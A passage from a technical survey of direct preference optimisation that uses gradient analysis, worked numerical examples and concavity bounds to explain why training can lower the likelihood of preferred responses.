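The slope $f'$ increases by $a$ everywhere, and this constant cancels from the f-DPO loss just as the 1s did for the KL. The condition on the slope at zero is also unaffected. The RLHF problem and the training loss are therefore the same as before, but the minimum of $f$ has moved.

For example, $t\log t-t+1$ defines the same reverse KL and the same DPO loss as $t\log t$, but its minimum is at 1, so DPO meets the criterion with the first function and not with the second. Similarly, adding $t-1$ to SquaredPO's function leaves the loss unchanged but moves the function's minimum from 1 to 0.567, the value for χPO. For any smooth convex $f$, subtracting $f'(1)(t-1)$ puts a minimum at 1, so the criterion cannot distinguish one such function from another.

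Adding $a(t-1)$ does change the restricted problem, because the training responses alone need not keep the same total probability. The extra term puts a price on that total, or a bonus if $a$ is negative. For the reverse KL, the limit on a training response becomes

$$\Delta(y)\ \le\ \frac{r(y)-\hat r}{\beta}-1-a.$$

With equal rewards, $a=0$ gives a limit of −1 nat, $a=-1$ gives zero, and $a=-2$ allows a rise of one nat. All these restricted problems lead to the same DPO loss. The position of the minimum therefore depends on the choice of problem, which does not affect a model trained on the loss.

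The paper and its appendices do not discuss this freedom to choose the linear term. One appendix compares DPO, χPO and SquaredPO by the positions of their minima, and another gives the full solution of the restricted problem, but neither determines the linear term or gives a reason to prefer one version over another.

The losses themselves do differ, and the difference shows up when both log-ratios shift together. The table gives the loss on one pair with $\beta=0.01$ and a margin of 1 nat throughout:

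| $\Delta_w,\ \Delta_l$ | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +1 | 0.688 | 0.665 | 0.694 |
| 0, −1 | 0.688 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| −5, −6 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.00000005 |

At a fixed margin, the DPO loss is the same whether both responses have gained or lost probability. The χPO loss is lower when both have gained probability, although it is nearly the same as DPO's once both have fallen far. The SquaredPO loss is lower when both have lost probability, and a joint fall can reduce it almost to zero. Judged by these loss values, χPO resists displacement more than SquaredPO, which reverses their order under the criterion. The linear term does not affect this comparison because it cancels from every entry in the table.

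Pipano and colleagues attribute SquaredPO's smaller falls to its adaptive coefficient. The loss resembles DPO with β divided by $t$, so a preferred response that loses probability gets a larger coefficient, which they expect to push its probability back up. But the dispreferred response's coefficient grows too. If both responses have lost 5 nats, SquaredPO's gradient raises the preferred response and lowers the dispreferred one about 890 times as strongly as DPO's does. This corrects a margin that is too small but does little to restore the probability that both responses have lost.

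A simpler explanation is that the SquaredPO loss becomes small after much smaller changes in likelihood. If the preferred response's likelihood stays fixed and $\beta=0.01$, the DPO loss reaches 0.1 only after the dispreferred response's log-likelihood has fallen by 225 nats, whereas the SquaredPO loss reaches 0.1 after a fall of about 4 nats. SquaredPO's gradient would then shrink early, which would explain the smaller falls, the rarity of continued decline and the win rates close to 50 per cent. Training DPO with a much larger $\beta$ would help to test this explanation, because its gradient would also shrink early, but Pipano and colleagues used the same $\beta$ for both losses and did not tune SquaredPO's settings.

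## When does a training step raise the preferred response?

Many policies have the same DPO loss, so the one a model reaches depends on how gradient descent changes its parameters. For a small step on a single pair, the sizes of the two responses' gradients and the overlap between them determine whether each log-likelihood rises or falls.

### One step on one pair

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ with respect to the trainable parameters. Each is the direction in parameter space that raises its response's log-likelihood fastest. The gradient of the DPO loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,(g_w-g_l)$, so plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

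$$C\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)>0.$$

To first order, a small change in the parameters changes a log-likelihood by the inner product of that change with the log-likelihood's gradient. Write $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ for the changes over this one step, as opposed to the total changes $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ since the reference. Then

$$\delta_w\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \delta_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

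The term $\|g_w\|^2$ is the effect of pushing the preferred response up. The inner product is the side effect of pushing the dispreferred response down, and it is positive when the same parameter changes raise both responses. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". It allows three outcomes:

| Inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ | Preferred | Dispreferred |
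|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Above $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

A training step cannot lower the likelihood of the preferred response while raising that of the dispreferred one. The inner product would have to exceed both squared norms, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most $\|g_w\|\,\|g_l\|$, which is never more than the larger squared norm. The margin changes by $\delta_w-\delta_l\approx C\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative.

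Suppose the squared gradient norms are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the dispreferred one, and the inner product of the gradients is 5. The preferred log-likelihood changes by $C(4-5)=-C$ and the dispreferred one by $C(5-9)=-4C$. Both fall, but the margin rises by $3C$.

Dividing by the norms shows that the preferred response rises exactly when the cosine of the angle between the gradients is below $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. In the example the cosine is 5/6 and the ratio is 2/3, so the preferred response falls. Because a cosine is at most one, the preferred response cannot fall when its gradient is at least as large as the dispreferred response's. Likewise, the dispreferred response cannot rise when its gradient is at least as large as the preferred response's. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives both guarantees as bounds on the changes in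 probability. Displacement therefore requires both a larger gradient for the dispreferred response and a strong overlap between the gradients. Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred gradient was often larger.

Jian and colleagues tracked these quantities while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO. The log-likelihood of the preferred response rose slowly at first and then declined, while that of the dispreferred response fell throughout. The measured value of $\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ started positive and later turned negative, as expected from the formula.

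The softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, could cause this reversal because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores is large when the token is unlikely. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the gradient's squared norm is 0.02 for a token of probability 0.9 and 1.62 for a token of probability 0.1. As DPO makes the dispreferred response's tokens less likely, their gradients tend to grow. If the angle between $g_w$ and $g_l$ stays the same, their inner product grows too and can exceed $\|g_w\|^2$.

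### How the loss changes the balance

Other losses can weight the two gradients unequally. If a step moves the parameters along $d_w g_w-d_l g_l$ with positive weights, Yuan and colleagues show that the preferred response rises and the dispreferred one falls when, respectively,

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\frac{d_w}{d_l}\|g_w\|^2,\qquad \langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\frac{d_l}{d_w}\|g_l\|^2.$$

Raising the ratio $d_w/d_l$ relaxes the condition on the preferred response and tightens the one on the dispreferred response. The two conditions cannot both fail, which follows from multiplying them and applying Cauchy–Schwarz again. In the earlier example, a ratio between 1.25 and 1.8 makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred response less likely. Both responses become less likely below that range and more likely above it.

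| Loss | $d_w/d_l$ |
|---|---|
| DPO, or any other function of $M$ alone | $1$ |
| SimPO | $T_l/T_w$ |
| SPPO | $\dfrac{\beta^{-1}-\log\pi(y_w)}{\beta^{-1}+\log\pi(y_l)}$ |
| DPO plus an NLL term of weight $\lambda$ | $1+\dfrac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)}$ |

For losses that depend only on $M$, the shape of the loss affects the size of the step but not the balance between the two gradients. This helps explain why changing the shape did not stop both likelihoods from falling on TL;DR. With IPO, the whole step changes sign once the margin passes its target, and the margin shrinks.

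SimPO divides each gradient by the length of its response. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and the dispreferred one 200, with squared gradient norms of 4 and 16 and an inner product of 6.4. DPO lowers both responses. SimPO gives the preferred gradient twice the weight of the dispreferred one, which raises the preferred response and lowers the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues therefore expect SimPO to behave better than DPO when lengths differ greatly. But the benefit depends on gradient norms growing roughly in proportion to length. If the dispreferred response's squared norm were 8 and the inner product 4.5, the same weighting would raise both responses. When the responses are equally long, SimPO weights the two gradients equally, as DPO does.

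**SPPO**'s ratio is above one because log-likelihoods are negative, provided that $\beta^{-1}$ is large enough to keep the denominator positive. With $\beta^{-1}=1000$ and log-likelihoods of −120 and −100, the ratio is 1.24. Yuan and colleagues derive the ratio from a simplified loss that leaves out the reference policy. If log-ratios replace the log-likelihoods, the ratio starts at one and rises above it only when $\Delta_w+\Delta_l$ is negative. With log-ratios of −6 and −16, it is about 1.02, so SPPO's advantage over DPO is much smaller.

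An NLL term with coefficient $\lambda$ adds $\lambda$ to the preferred response's weight and leaves the dispreferred response's weight unchanged. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss gives each response a weight of 0.05. In the example with squared norms 4 and 9, a $\lambda$ between 0.0125 and 0.04 then raises the preferred response and lowers the dispreferred one. As the margin grows, the DPO weights shrink while $\lambda$ stays fixed. With $\lambda=0.02$, the ratio of the preferred weight to the dispreferred weight is 1.4 at the start and about 5.2 at a margin of 30 nats. At that margin, a training step would raise both responses if the gradients had not changed.

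### Where the overlap comes from

The inner product of two whole responses combines the effects of many tokens. To find out which tokens make it large, Yuan and colleagues analyse simplified models in which the two responses differ in only one place.

They begin with single-token responses and a model in which only the last layer is trainable. The hidden state $h$, the vector that the frozen layers pass to the last layer, is the same for both tokens. They assume that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens that includes these two, and prove that the inner product is negative. DPO therefore raises the probability of the preferred token and lowers that of the dispreferred one.

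The directions do not depend on the even spread. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the model's current probabilities for the two tokens. Working out the gradients for any starting probabilities gives

$$\delta_w\approx C\,\|h\|^2\,(1-p_w+p_l),\qquad \delta_l\approx -C\,\|h\|^2\,(1+p_w-p_l).$$

The first expression is never negative and the second is never positive.

Suppose next that the responses have several tokens and differ only in the last one, such as "The answer is yes" and "The answer is no". At the last position, the probability of the preferred token still rises and that of the dispreferred token falls. The earlier tokens are identical and follow identical text, so their gradients cancel when DPO subtracts $g_l$ from $g_w$. Their probabilities can still change, by the same amount in both responses, because the update to the last token changes weights that every position uses. If this shared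 change is larger than the change at the last token, both responses become more likely or both become less likely. The shared change can build up over more tokens when the opening is longer.

To explain a fall, Yuan and colleagues consider responses that differ at one token in the middle and then continue with identical text. They treat the scores at each position as the trainable parameters. They also borrow an assumption from *Smaug*: at every later position, the shared token is at least as probable after the preferred version as after the dispreferred one, and every other token is at most as probable. One DPO step then has three effects on the preferred response:

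- the tokens before the difference do not change;
- the token at the difference rises, by $C(1-p_w+p_l)$;
- the tokens after the difference fall or stay the same.

A two-token vocabulary shows why the log-probabilities of later tokens fall. Suppose the next shared token has probability 0.8 after the preferred version and 0.6 after the dispreferred one. Its log-probability gradients with respect to the two scores are (0.2, −0.2) and (0.4, −0.4). The gradient is larger after the dispreferred version because the token is less probable there. DPO moves the scores in the direction of the difference, (−0.2, 0.2), which lowers the shared token's score. The token's log-probability falls by $0.08C$ in the preferred response and $0.16C$ in the dispreferred one. If the two differing tokens were equally likely, the log-probability of the preferred one rises by $C$. Thirteen such tokens in the shared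 ending are therefore enough to lower the preferred response's total log-probability.

The calculation uses the same scores for both versions of the ending, although their contexts differ. If each context had its own separate parameters for the scores, the ending's probability would rise in the preferred response, because training on the dispreferred response would not affect it. If the two contexts gave identical predictions, the gradients would cancel and the probability would not change. The fall therefore requires contexts that are similar enough to share parameters but different enough to give different probabilities. It also depends on the assumption from *Smaug*. If the probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 were swapped, the shared token's probability would rise in both responses.

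### The sentiment test

Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 small on short messages such as "1 week to my Birthday!". The preferred response gave the correct sentiment and the dispreferred one the opposite. They fine-tuned the model before running DPO, and wrote the answers in four formats:

| Format | Preferred response to a positive message |
|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. |
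| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. |

The preferred log-likelihood rose only in the single-token format. It fell with the short suffix and fell further with the long one. The cosine similarity between the gradients soon became negative in the single-token format and stayed negative. It was positive with the short suffix and higher with the long one.

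In a token-by-token comparison for one example with a prefix and suffix, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, with a cosine below zero. The gradients for identical tokens were strongly aligned, with some cosines close to one. The overlap between the two answers' gradients therefore came mainly from the shared words, and the word that differed reduced it.

These results support the proposed mechanism, but the theory predicted the order of the formats better than the direction of change. With the short and long suffixes, the measured inner products were small enough that the formula predicted a rise in the preferred response's likelihood, but the likelihood fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may have been too loose.

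### Treating the two probabilities as free variables

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, offer a different explanation, in which the dispreferred response gets a stronger push as it becomes less likely. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities, as if training could set each one directly. Writing $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for these probabilities,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\pi_w}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)}{\pi_w},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\pi_l}=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)}{\pi_l}.$$

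The ratio of the dispreferred response's derivative to the preferred response's is $-\pi_w/\pi_l$. If the preferred response is 100 times as probable as the dispreferred one, the dispreferred derivative is 100 times as large in magnitude. As $\pi_l$ approaches zero with $\pi_w$ fixed and $\beta<1$, the preferred derivative vanishes and the dispreferred one goes to infinity.

From this they predict the three "D"s of the title: a drastic drop in the likelihood of the dispreferred response, a degradation of training into only suppressing that response, and a dispersion of probability onto responses outside the data. They expect the preferred response to become less likely in the later stages because it shares many tokens with the dispreferred one and training no longer does much to raise its likelihood directly.

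A small three-layer network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts illustrates the argument. Eight of the responses appear in the preference data, and each starts with a probability of 0.12. The preferred responses became more likely early in training and less likely later, while the two responses outside the data gained probability. The derivative with respect to $\pi_l$ became very large, as it must whenever $\pi_l$ is tiny.

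Training adjusts the network's parameters, though, not $\pi_l$ itself. By the chain rule, the gradient of $\pi_l$ with respect to the parameters is $\pi_l\,g_l$. Multiplying by the derivative above cancels $\pi_l$ and leaves $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,g_l$. The preferred response has the same coefficient with the opposite sign. Both coefficients therefore shrink equally as the margin grows, and the explosion disappears. Yan and colleagues concede part of this point in an appendix, where they say that the gradients on individual token scores have the same scale for both responses.

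Their comparison with reward models has the same problem. They note that in reward-model training, the derivatives for the two rewards are equal and opposite. But the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to $\beta\Delta_w$ and $\beta\Delta_l$, which serve as the rewards in DPO, are also equal and opposite. The imbalance comes from differentiating with respect to probabilities for DPO but with respect to rewards for the reward model.

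A limited form of the asymmetry remains when the model shares parameters. As the dispreferred response's tokens become less likely, $g_l$ tends to grow, as in the softmax example. But the squared norm of a token's gradient with respect to the scores never exceeds 2, so this growth is bounded at the score level. Whether the growth lowers the preferred response's likelihood still depends on how much the two gradients overlap, which cannot be determined from the free-variable argument.

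Yan and colleagues also used DPO to train two Baichuan2 models on maths problems. Their theory predicts less damage when the model itself writes the responses, because the dispreferred ones then start with a higher probability, which takes longer to become negligible. The table shows the percentage of answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

| Preferred responses | Dispreferred responses | 13B model | 33B model |
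|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen 7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen 7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Training on the model family's own responses worked best at both model sizes, and it also gave the slowest fall in the likelihood of the dispreferred response. This agrees with the prediction but does not isolate the effect of the asymmetry, because changing the source of a response also changes its style, its quality and its resemblance to the other response in the pair. The 33B model also did better when both responses came from outside the model family than when only one did, whichever one it was. We would not expect this if there were simply a penalty for unlikely responses.

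### Changes in probability with shared parameters

Jian and colleagues also study probabilities, but they keep the dependence on the parameters. A small change in a response's probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so one step changes the two probabilities by about $\pi_w\delta_w$ and $\pi_l\delta_l$. The signs are the same as before, but the sizes depend on how likely each response already was, and for a long response they are extremely small.

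They also claim that the preferred response's probability never falls by more than the dispreferred response's. Their proof reverses an inequality when the inner product is positive, the only case where displacement can occur. The earlier example contradicts the claim. With log-likelihood changes of $-C$ and $-4C$, the probabilities fall by $C\pi_w$ and $4C\pi_l$. If $\pi_w$ is 0.5 and $\pi_l$ is 0.1, the preferred response's probability falls by $0.5C$ and the dispreferred response's by only $0.4C$. DPO guarantees an increase in the difference between the log-likelihoods, but not between the probabilities.

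Another of their theorems states that when the preferred and dispreferred responses both lose probability, most of it goes to the model's most likely response. The proof assumes that all responses other than these three have negligible probability, which barely changes. Since probabilities sum to one, most of what the first two responses lose must then go to the third. The assumption is reasonable for a short factual answer but not for ordinary text, where even the most likely response may have a tiny probability.

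To illustrate the theorem, they asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the product of 11 and 12, then ran DPO on five correct and five incorrect answers drawn from 500 samples. They left the model's most likely answer out of the training pairs. There was no displacement, since the correct answers became more likely on average and the incorrect ones less likely, but the omitted answer also became more likely.

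### What real training adds

The formulas for $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ describe an infinitesimal step of plain gradient descent on one pair. A real training step is finite, uses many pairs and usually relies on an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient.

The finite step size may be the least important of these. Jian and colleagues estimate that with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a gradient norm near one, the first-order effect is around $10^{-5}$ and the neglected terms around $10^{-10}$. Their estimate leaves out the curvature of the log-likelihood, which can be large in a neural network. When only the last layer is trainable, log-likelihoods are concave in the weights, so the neglected terms can only make both responses less likely than the formula predicts. An error in that direction could explain the failed predictions in the sentiment test, but if the estimate holds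 there, the error would be too small unless the first-order terms nearly cancelled.

Other pairs can matter far more. In a batch of $B$ pairs, the preferred response of pair $i$ changes by about

$$\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}C_j\,\big\langle g_w^{(i)},\,g_w^{(j)}-g_l^{(j)}\big\rangle.$$

Only one of the $B$ terms comes from the pair itself. Suppose one pair has gradients $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(0,1)$, and another has $g_w=(0,2)$ and $g_l=(2,0)$, with the same $C$. Alone, the first pair's preferred response would rise by $C$ and its dispreferred response would fall by $C$. With both pairs in the batch, the preferred response falls by $0.5C$ and the dispreferred one rises by $0.5C$. A step on a single pair cannot have both of these effects on that pair. The batch loss still falls, because the second pair's margin grows by more than the first pair's shrinks.

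For a held-out pair, every term in the sum comes from other pairs, so the single-pair condition cannot determine whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely. In the sentiment test, many pairs used the same suffix, and updates from one message could make the shared words less likely in the answers to others. This may partly explain why the preferred responses became less likely even though their own pairs satisfied the condition.

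Momentum averages the current gradient with earlier ones, so previous batches also affect each step. In a common form with a coefficient of 0.9, the current gradient has a weight of 0.1 and the running average of earlier gradients has a weight of 0.9. The likelihood of a preferred response can therefore keep falling for several steps after the current gradient alone would raise it.

Adam uses momentum and also divides each coordinate of the step by the typical size of recent gradients in that coordinate. If we ignore the momentum and hold these divisors fixed, the change in the preferred response becomes proportional to

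$$\big\langle g_w,\,D\,(g_w-g_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. Cauchy–Schwarz still applies to this rescaled inner product, so a single pair still has only three possible outcomes. The rescaling can, however, change which of them occurs.

For example, let $g_w=(2,1)$ and $g_l=(3,0)$. Plain gradient descent moves along $(-1,1)$, which lowers the preferred response by $C$ and the dispreferred one by $3C$. If recent gradients have been four times as large in the first coordinate as in the second, Adam shrinks the first coordinate's step by a factor of four relative to the second, so the direction becomes $(-0.25,1)$. The preferred response then rises by $0.5C$ and the dispreferred one falls by $0.75C$. Jian and colleagues trained their models with AdamW, a version of Adam, so the ordinary inner product, even if measured exactly, would not fully determine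 the direction of their updates.

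## When do convexity arguments settle the direction of change?

First-order formulas are reliable only for small steps. In a log-linear policy, a convexity argument can extend them to steps of any length, because every response's log-likelihood is a concave function of the trainable weights. The DPO loss is convex in the margin, but that does not determine the direction in which either likelihood moves.

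### Convexity of the loss

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss is convex in the log-ratios of all the responses to a prompt, and strictly convex except when every log-ratio shifts by the same amount. Such a shift changes the common level of the two likelihoods, which, as we saw earlier, real datasets do not determine.

The loss can also be convex in the model's weights. A log-linear policy has the form

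$$\pi_v(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{v\cdot\varphi(y)}}{Z(v)},$$

where $\varphi(y)$ is a fixed list of numbers, or features, that describe a response, and $v$ is a list of trainable weights that start at zero. The normaliser $Z(v)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the margin, leaving $M=v\cdot(\varphi_w-\varphi_l)$. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, point out that DPO then amounts to logistic regression on the difference in features. They use this to show that gradient descent approaches the lowest loss exponentially fast. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) likewise finds the loss strongly convex for these policies, which means that a single choice of weights minimises it.

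These results guarantee that training can find the minimum, but the preferred response may still be less probable there than under the reference. Giving up convexity of the loss would therefore cost little for the present question. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, argue that preference optimisation does not need it. They derive a broad family of objectives from a theory of human choice, and the family includes non-convex losses. (The convexity of $f$ in an f-divergence, which Pipano and colleagues showed to be unnecessary, is a separate matter.)

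### Concavity of the log-likelihood

Taking logarithms of the log-linear policy gives

$$\Delta(y)=v\cdot\varphi(y)-A(v),\qquad A(v)=\log Z(v)=\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{v\cdot\varphi(y')}\big].$$

The logarithm of an average of exponentials is convex, so $A$ is convex and $\Delta(y)$ is concave. At $v=0$, $A$ is zero and its slope is $\bar\varphi$, the average feature list under the reference. A convex function never goes below its tangent, so $A(v)\ge v\cdot\bar\varphi$ and

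$$\Delta(y)\le v\cdot\big(\varphi(y)-\bar\varphi\big).$$

The right-hand side is the first-order prediction. If the predicted change in a response's likelihood is zero or negative, the likelihood does not rise, however far the weights have moved. Because $v$ is the total change in the weights, the inequality holds for any number of pairs, any loss and any optimiser.

The forward KL measures the gap exactly. Averaging $\Delta(y)$ over the reference's responses gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_v)=v\cdot\bar\varphi-A(v)$, and substituting for $A(v)$ yields

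$$\Delta(y)=v\cdot\big(\varphi(y)-\bar\varphi\big)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_v).$$

Every response to the prompt ends up below its first-order prediction by the same amount.

A lower bound on $\Delta(y)$ therefore needs only an upper bound on this KL. Write $v=su$, where $u$ is a fixed direction and $s$ is the length of the step. Call $a(y)=u\cdot\varphi(y)$ the score of a response, and write $\bar a$ for the average score under the reference. If all the scores lie within a range $D$, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, limits the KL to $s^2D^2/8$. Together the two bounds are

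$$s\big(a(y)-\bar a\big)-\frac{s^2D^2}{8}\ \le\ \Delta(y)\ \le\ s\big(a(y)-\bar a\big).$$

A response with an above-average score therefore gains likelihood whenever $s$ is below $8(a(y)-\bar a)/D^2$, while one with an average or below-average score never gains likelihood.

For example, suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model. The preferred response has a score of 1, the dispreferred response has a score of 0, and the third, which is not in the training pair, has a score of 2. The table shows the changes in log-likelihood at $s=1$.

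| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Upper bound | 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Actual change | −0.31 | −1.31 | +0.69 |
| Lower bound | −0.50 | −1.50 | +0.50 |

The first-order formula predicts no change in the log-probability of the preferred response because the response's score equals the average. The log-probability nevertheless falls by 0.31 nats, which equals the forward KL.

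For longer steps, the quadratic term makes the lower bound very loose, and a simpler bound is better. Because $A$ cannot exceed $s$ times the highest score, a response's log-probability falls by at most $s$ times the difference between the highest score and its own. In the example, this limits the preferred response's fall to $s$ nats, which is tighter than the Hoeffding bound once $s$ exceeds 2.

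### Training on a single pair

Each gradient step on a single pair changes the weights by a multiple of $\varphi_w-\varphi_l$. If training starts from the reference, the weights therefore stay on one straight line, and a response's score is its projection on that line. This is true of any loss that depends only on the margin, so DPO and IPO follow the same line and differ only in how fast and how far they move along it.

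Because $\Delta_w$ is concave along the line and starts at zero, it can rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise and then fall. (It can also stay constant if all responses have the same score as the preferred one, but then the pair has no margin to train.) Once it starts to fall, it cannot rise again while the margin keeps growing.

Whether it eventually falls depends on the highest score. Suppose some other response $z$ has a score that exceeds the preferred response's by $\gamma$. Then $\Delta_w=\Delta_z-s\gamma$. Since the probability of $z$ cannot exceed one,

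$$\Delta_w\le-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-s\gamma.$$

The right-hand side decreases without limit as $s$ grows, so the preferred response's probability approaches zero. A small reference probability for $z$ only delays this. The table uses the same scores as before (1, 0 and 2) and compares two starting probabilities for the third response, 1/3 and one in a million. The other two responses share the remaining probability equally. With these scores, $s$ equals the margin.

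| Margin (nats) | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | $\Delta_w$, third starts at 1/3 | $\Delta_w$, third starts at $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | −0.31 | +0.38 |
| 5 | 0.474 | −3.91 | +0.69 |
| 10 | 0.313 | −8.90 | +0.65 |
| 15 | 0.201 | −13.90 | −1.33 |
| 20 | 0.127 | −18.90 | −6.19 |

With the rare third response, the preferred response is more probable than at the start until the margin reaches about 13 nats. A developer who stopped training at a loss of 0.3 would therefore see a successful run, but if training continued to a loss of 0.13, the preferred response would become nearly 500 times less probable than under the reference.

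The bag-of-words model that Fisch and colleagues analysed is a special case in which the features are token counts. In their example, where *accc* is preferred to *bccc*, the preferred response has a projection of 1 and *aaaa* has a projection of 4, so probability eventually shifts to *aaaa*. The average projection starts at zero, so the probability of *accc* rises at first.

Real training uses many preference pairs, and their combined gradient changes direction because their margins grow at different rates. The weights then stop moving in a straight line, and the likelihood of a preferred response can rise again after it has begun to fall.

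### One free parameter per response

If each response has its own parameter, $\varphi_w-\varphi_l$ has a 1 for the preferred response, a −1 for the dispreferred one and zeros elsewhere. The preferred response then has the highest projection onto this vector, so training on that pair always raises the preferred response's probability.

The same holds for many pairs if no response appears twice and every step uses the whole dataset. All the margins start at zero and receive identical updates, so every preferred parameter rises and every dispreferred one falls by the same amount. The preferred responses together end up with all the probability. Under the same assumptions, as we saw earlier, DPO also has minimisers that put nearly all the probability on text outside the data, but plain gradient descent from the reference does not approach them. Displacement in this setting requires some departure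 from these conditions, such as responses that share parameters or appear in several pairs.

*The Importance of Online Data* describes a simulation that is hard to reconcile with this. It treats 500 responses as independent and draws preference pairs from only half of them. During DPO, the average probability of the other half rose. If each response has its own score in a softmax, a plain gradient step on a pair raises one score by as much as it lowers the other, and the scores of untrained responses stay at zero. Starting from a uniform reference, $Z$ therefore cannot fall below one, so the untrained responses cannot gain probability. The reported rise must depend on another feature of the set-up, such as the optimiser, the starting point or the way the probabilities were parameterised.

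### The exact optimum of the RLHF objective

The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has the same form, with $r(y)/\beta$ in place of $v\cdot\varphi(y)$. This holds without any assumption about features, provided that the model can represent every policy. Writing $\bar r$ for the average reward of the reference's responses and $\pi^*$ for the optimum, the same steps give

$$\Delta^*(y)=\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z=\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{\beta}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

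A response whose reward is below the reference's average must therefore lose probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the rewards span a range $R$, $\log Z$ lies between the lowest and highest values of $r/\beta$, so no log-likelihood can change by more than $R/\beta$ in either direction. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this bound is 10 nats. *The Importance of Online Data* shows that the average change over the trained model's responses, which is the reverse KL, is at most $2R'/\beta$ if the learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. As noted earlier, neither bound is guaranteed under DPO.

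An above-average reward does not guarantee that a response gains probability. The reward must exceed $\beta\log Z$, which rises from the average reward towards the highest one as $\beta$ shrinks. Suppose again that a response's reward equals the share of reference responses it beats.

| β | Share of reference responses that a response must beat to gain probability | Share of preferred responses that lose probability |
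|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 54% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 59% |

The last column assumes that each preferred response is the better of two independent draws from the reference. The better of two draws is often still mediocre, so at $\beta=0.1$ a model that optimised the RLHF objective perfectly would make most of the preferred responses less likely. This decrease would be correct, because the probability would move to responses with higher rewards.

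*The Importance of Online Data* constructs a case in which DPO lowers the likelihood of both responses it trains on. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) and are equally likely under the reference. Suppose the reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, which makes the rewards 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints these weights in the opposite order, but its conclusion requires the order used here.) The data compare only the first two responses, and judges usually prefer the second. Because the features are evenly spaced, raising the second response's log-likelihood relative to the first raises the third's relative to the second by the same amount. With $\beta=10$, enough data and perfect optimisation, DPO changes the three log-likelihoods by −0.52, −0.07 and +0.38. The third response, which has the highest reward, gains probability even though it appears in no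 comparison.

The paper also reports a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. The preference pairs covered 50 of these responses, but not the best one. Both DPO and an online reinforcement-learning method lowered the average log-probability of a sample of preferred responses and raised the log-probability of the best response. The simulation's true reward was linear in the features that the policy used, so the conditions favoured correct generalisation.

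When the features are too limited, the same mechanism can lower the wrong response. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with one trainable weight $\theta$ and three responses that start out equally likely:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feature | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Judges usually prefer the first, so DPO increases $\theta$. Because the average feature is zero, the concavity bound gives $\Delta\le-\theta$ for the second response, which is the best of the three. Its probability must therefore fall, even with accurate labels, unlimited data and exact optimisation. If we ignore the rare comparisons and set $\beta=10$, $\theta$ reaches 0.1, the best response's probability falls from 33.3 to 30.1 per cent, and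 the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. Maximising the RLHF objective with the same single weight would have made $\theta$ negative and raised the best response's probability.

The concavity bound implies a fall in both examples. Whether that fall is desirable depends on how well the features match the reward and on which responses the judges compared.
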